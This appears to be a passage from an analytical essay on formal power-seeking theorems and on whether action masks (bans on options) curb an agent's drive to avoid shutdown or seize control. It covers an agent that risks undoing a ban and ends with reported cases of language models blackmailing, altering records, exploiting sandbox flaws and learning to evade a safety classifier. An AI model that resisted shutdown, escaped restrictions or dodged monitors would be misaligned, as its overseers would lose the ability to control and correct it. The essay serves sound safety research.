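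A ban that reliably closed off near-absolute power would remove the case where the theory predicts the most and leave the agent with ordinary trade-offs, where the theory often predicts little. But if the agent has some chance of undoing the ban, it may accept a considerable risk to do so. Suppose the best permitted outcome is worth 0.75 to the robot, the best forbidden one 0.9, and a failed attempt to lift the ban 0. The attempt is worthwhile if it fails less than one time in six. If the best permitted outcome is instead worth 0.88, the attempt must fail less than one time in 45 to be worthwhile. The robot therefore has less reason to attack a ban when the best permitted outcome is nearly as good as the best forbidden one.

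Tarsney also considers agents that dislike power-seeking for its own sake. An agent with a strong enough aversion would refuse power no matter how useful it would be. But someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals has no reason to think an aversion more likely than an attraction, so agents may still tend to seek power on average.

### Rewards that people would actually choose

Tarsney and Gallow model an observer who is ignorant of the agent's goals, but designers are not ignorant of them in the same way. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent. The theorems therefore show at most that designers must exercise some judgement.

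In the later paper, Thorstad adds that an agent could not easily have had some permutations of its values. For example, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. These numbers can be swapped on paper, but different parents and a different upbringing would probably not have swapped them. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more permutations that favour crime, but it does not make Thorstad much more likely to commit a crime.

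A thought experiment in the same paper replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. If we accept this, designers have an easy remedy for power-seeking. Alternatively, we could argue that a sophisticated agent would see all the states of Dreamland as much the same, so the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do. In the lobby example, Dreamland would need eight states to be best half the time, but only two after a ban on seizing control. A mask therefore lets Dreamland be smaller, but gives us no more reason to think that counting states predicts what the agent will do.

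Turner raises a similar problem in later notes on the theorems. Designers reward features of the situation, such as points scored or dots eaten, rather than assigning a separate reward to every state, and nobody would ever choose most permutations of such a reward. Counting features instead of states would also resolve the Dreamland case, because Dreamland's states would count as one outcome if they differed in no feature that affects the reward.

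Suppose the robot writes letters at the first desk in the masked lobby, draws maps at the second, and produces nothing when it is off. The designer sets one weight for letters and another for maps.

| Weights | Best choice in the masked lobby |
|---|---|
| Both positive | Office |
| One positive, one negative | Office |
| Both negative | Off |

If both weights are negative, swapping them leaves both negative, so no permutation of that reward favours the office, and the claim that most permutations of every reward favour it is false. But few people would choose two negative weights, which reward the robot for producing as few letters and maps as possible. If at least one weight is positive, entering the office is always best, whereas counting the three end states gave a figure of two thirds. Turner gives a similar analysis of an agent that learns *StarCraft II* and whose reward depends on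 the resources it holds at the end. It would learn to gather resources if it had a positive weight, and to throw them away if all the weights were negative.

This also affects the earlier result that the tendency to stay on disappears when a ban leaves only shutdown and one other end state. If the ban removes the map desk and the designer gives letters a positive weight, the robot still always has a reason to stay on. Staying on and shutting down tie only if we count all the permutations of the reward, including those that make being off worth more than writing letters.

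Turner argues that the tendency disappears if the reward can depend on the complete record of the agent's actions, because as many reward functions then favour dying as surviving in a deterministic environment. A mask can bring a tendency back. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms and then takes two further actions, each from a list of four, so that each room allows 16 sequences. If a mask forbids two of the four actions in the second room, only 4 sequences remain there. With an independent random reward for each sequence, the best sequence is now in the first room 80% of the time. An agent whose reward depends on its own actions may therefore avoid places where the mask restricts it, even if those places lead to the same outcomes.

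Turner's deeper reservation is that a trained agent need not pursue its reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens whatever processing in the network led to it. An agent rewarded for picking up rubbish may learn to notice rubbish and collect it without aiming at the reward. Turner now thinks the first paper on the theorems relied heavily on the mistaken view that agents seek reward, and that the second paper relied on it less. The reservation applies less clearly to an agent that can work out what earns reward and plan accordingly.

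If Turner is right, the robot won't necessarily go through the laboratory door as soon as the mask is lifted. It has never used that door, so no reward has directly strengthened a habit of using it. But it hasn't learned to avoid the door either, and habits from similar rooms may carry over.

### Goals that training leaves open

One reply to these objections is that the tendency doesn't depend on optimal behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli require only that changing a parameter, such as the reward, redirects the agent. The reply still holds under a mask, but more weakly. The unrestricted robot in the lobby has eight alternatives to switching off, so a procedure that responds to rewards favours one of them for at least eight times as many permutations as it favours switching off. After the ban, the factor falls to two. Both factors count only outcomes that training can redirect the robot towards,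 which excludes a control room it never enters.

Krakovna and Kramar accept that an agent's goal may differ from its training reward, and ask which goals are consistent with its training. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in the training states is optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When testers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

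Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal drawn at random from this set. It then enters a new situation where it can shut down or continue, but can't return to any training state. Training doesn't determine the rewards for these new states, so swapping them produces another goal in the set. The agent collects the reward for shutting down only once, but it can collect the reward of a "recurrent state" repeatedly by returning to it. If the rewards are non-negative and the discounted visits to a recurrent state add up to more than 1, swapping its reward with the shutdown reward turns any goal that favours shutdown into one that favours continuing.

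If n recurrent states meet this condition, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, ignoring ties. The condition is fairly easy to meet. With γ = 0.9, a room where the robot can stay forever meets it if the robot can get there within 22 steps.

A mask that works in the new situation reduces n. Cutting eight recurrent states to two lowers the guaranteed share from 8/9 to 2/3. A mask that only keeps the robot moving has less effect. In the earlier example with two suites of two rooms, a ban on staying in any room raised the probability that switching off was best to about 38%. That calculation assumed that the robot receives the off state's reward at every step. Here it receives that reward only once, and it can still revisit all four rooms by walking back and forth. All four rooms count towards n if γ is above about 0.62, so staying on is still best for at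 least four fifths of compatible goals.

The mask may also fail to cover situations that are new to the agent. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem concerns states the agent never visited in training, where a designer is most likely to have overlooked an action. If the mask omits the new ways to seize control, the theorem applies as if there were no mask.

A mask during training also leaves more goals in the set. Suppose the robot in the lobby learns to settle at the first desk. If it was free to seize control, its choice rules out every goal that ranks some way of running the building above that desk. If a mask blocked control, its choice shows only that it prefers the first desk to the second and to being off. With independent random rewards for the nine outcomes, there is a two-thirds chance that it would prefer to run the building. Good behaviour under a mask is therefore weak evidence of how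 the robot would behave without one.

That figure relies on the random draw, which is the most doubtful assumption in the theorem. A learning algorithm may instead favour simple goals, or goals close to the one the designer intended. Krakovna and Kramar would like future work to relax the random-draw assumption, along with the assumptions that the agent learns a goal and that it can't return to familiar states. Thorstad adds that Krakovna and Kramar derive a tendency to avoid shutdown, not to pursue power.

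### Evidence from language models

Language models provide only indirect evidence on these questions, because developers do not draw a model's goals at random. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that frontier models from several developers took harmful actions, including blackmail, in staged scenarios. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic believes Claude's blackmail originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The company says that newer models no longer behave this way.

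If that explanation is right, Claude was following a pattern in its training text, and the number of goals that staying on would serve had little effect on its behavior. The two explanations can overlap, since some of that text describes machines that reason about why they need to survive. The improvement in newer models supports Thorstad's view that the designers' choices matter. But developers know these scenarios well, so the improvement does not show how a model would behave in a situation as unfamiliar as the one Krakovna and Kramar describe.

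Thorstad also argues that language models understand morality too well to pursue a badly stated goal regardless of the harm. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a good answer to a question is limited evidence of how a model will act during a long task. In case studies from 2026, Anthropic describes models that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf. In some of these cases, the model was pursuing a motive of its own against the user's instructions, such as protecting another model. Masking particular tools would probably not have prevented these actions, because an agent usually needs permission to edit files and write messages to do its job.

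Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* concerns restrictions more directly. The company searched records of recent internal evaluations for cases where a model had escaped its sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from outside systems. In evaluations run inside its own sandbox tooling, the company found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach outside resources. Models did use various mistakes in the sandboxes' setup, but none of these led to a breach of outside systems.

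A badly configured sandbox is like a mask with a gap. A strict mask makes the actions it covers impossible, but a model can still take a permitted action that leads to much the same result, as with the robot and the unlisted door to the control room. The review is therefore evidence that models sometimes use such gaps, but not that a mask fails to block the actions it covers or would fail if it covered every route.

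An agent also doesn't need a general desire for power to use a gap. In a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the model as willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but did not believe that it had dangerous coherent goals. This fits the argument in *The Veto Variable* that an agent's current goal can be reason enough to resist an obstacle.

After its review of sandboxes, Anthropic also described a new safeguard that resembles a runtime filter. If a classifier detects an attempt to probe or escape a test environment, or unexpected internet access, the safeguard blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike a shield computed from a correct model, a classifier can miss an attempt.

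If developers train the model with the classifier running, blocking an action and ending the task also creates an incentive to avoid triggering the classifier, because the model loses any reward it would have earned by finishing the task. The model could learn to stop probing, or to probe in ways that the classifier doesn't recognise.
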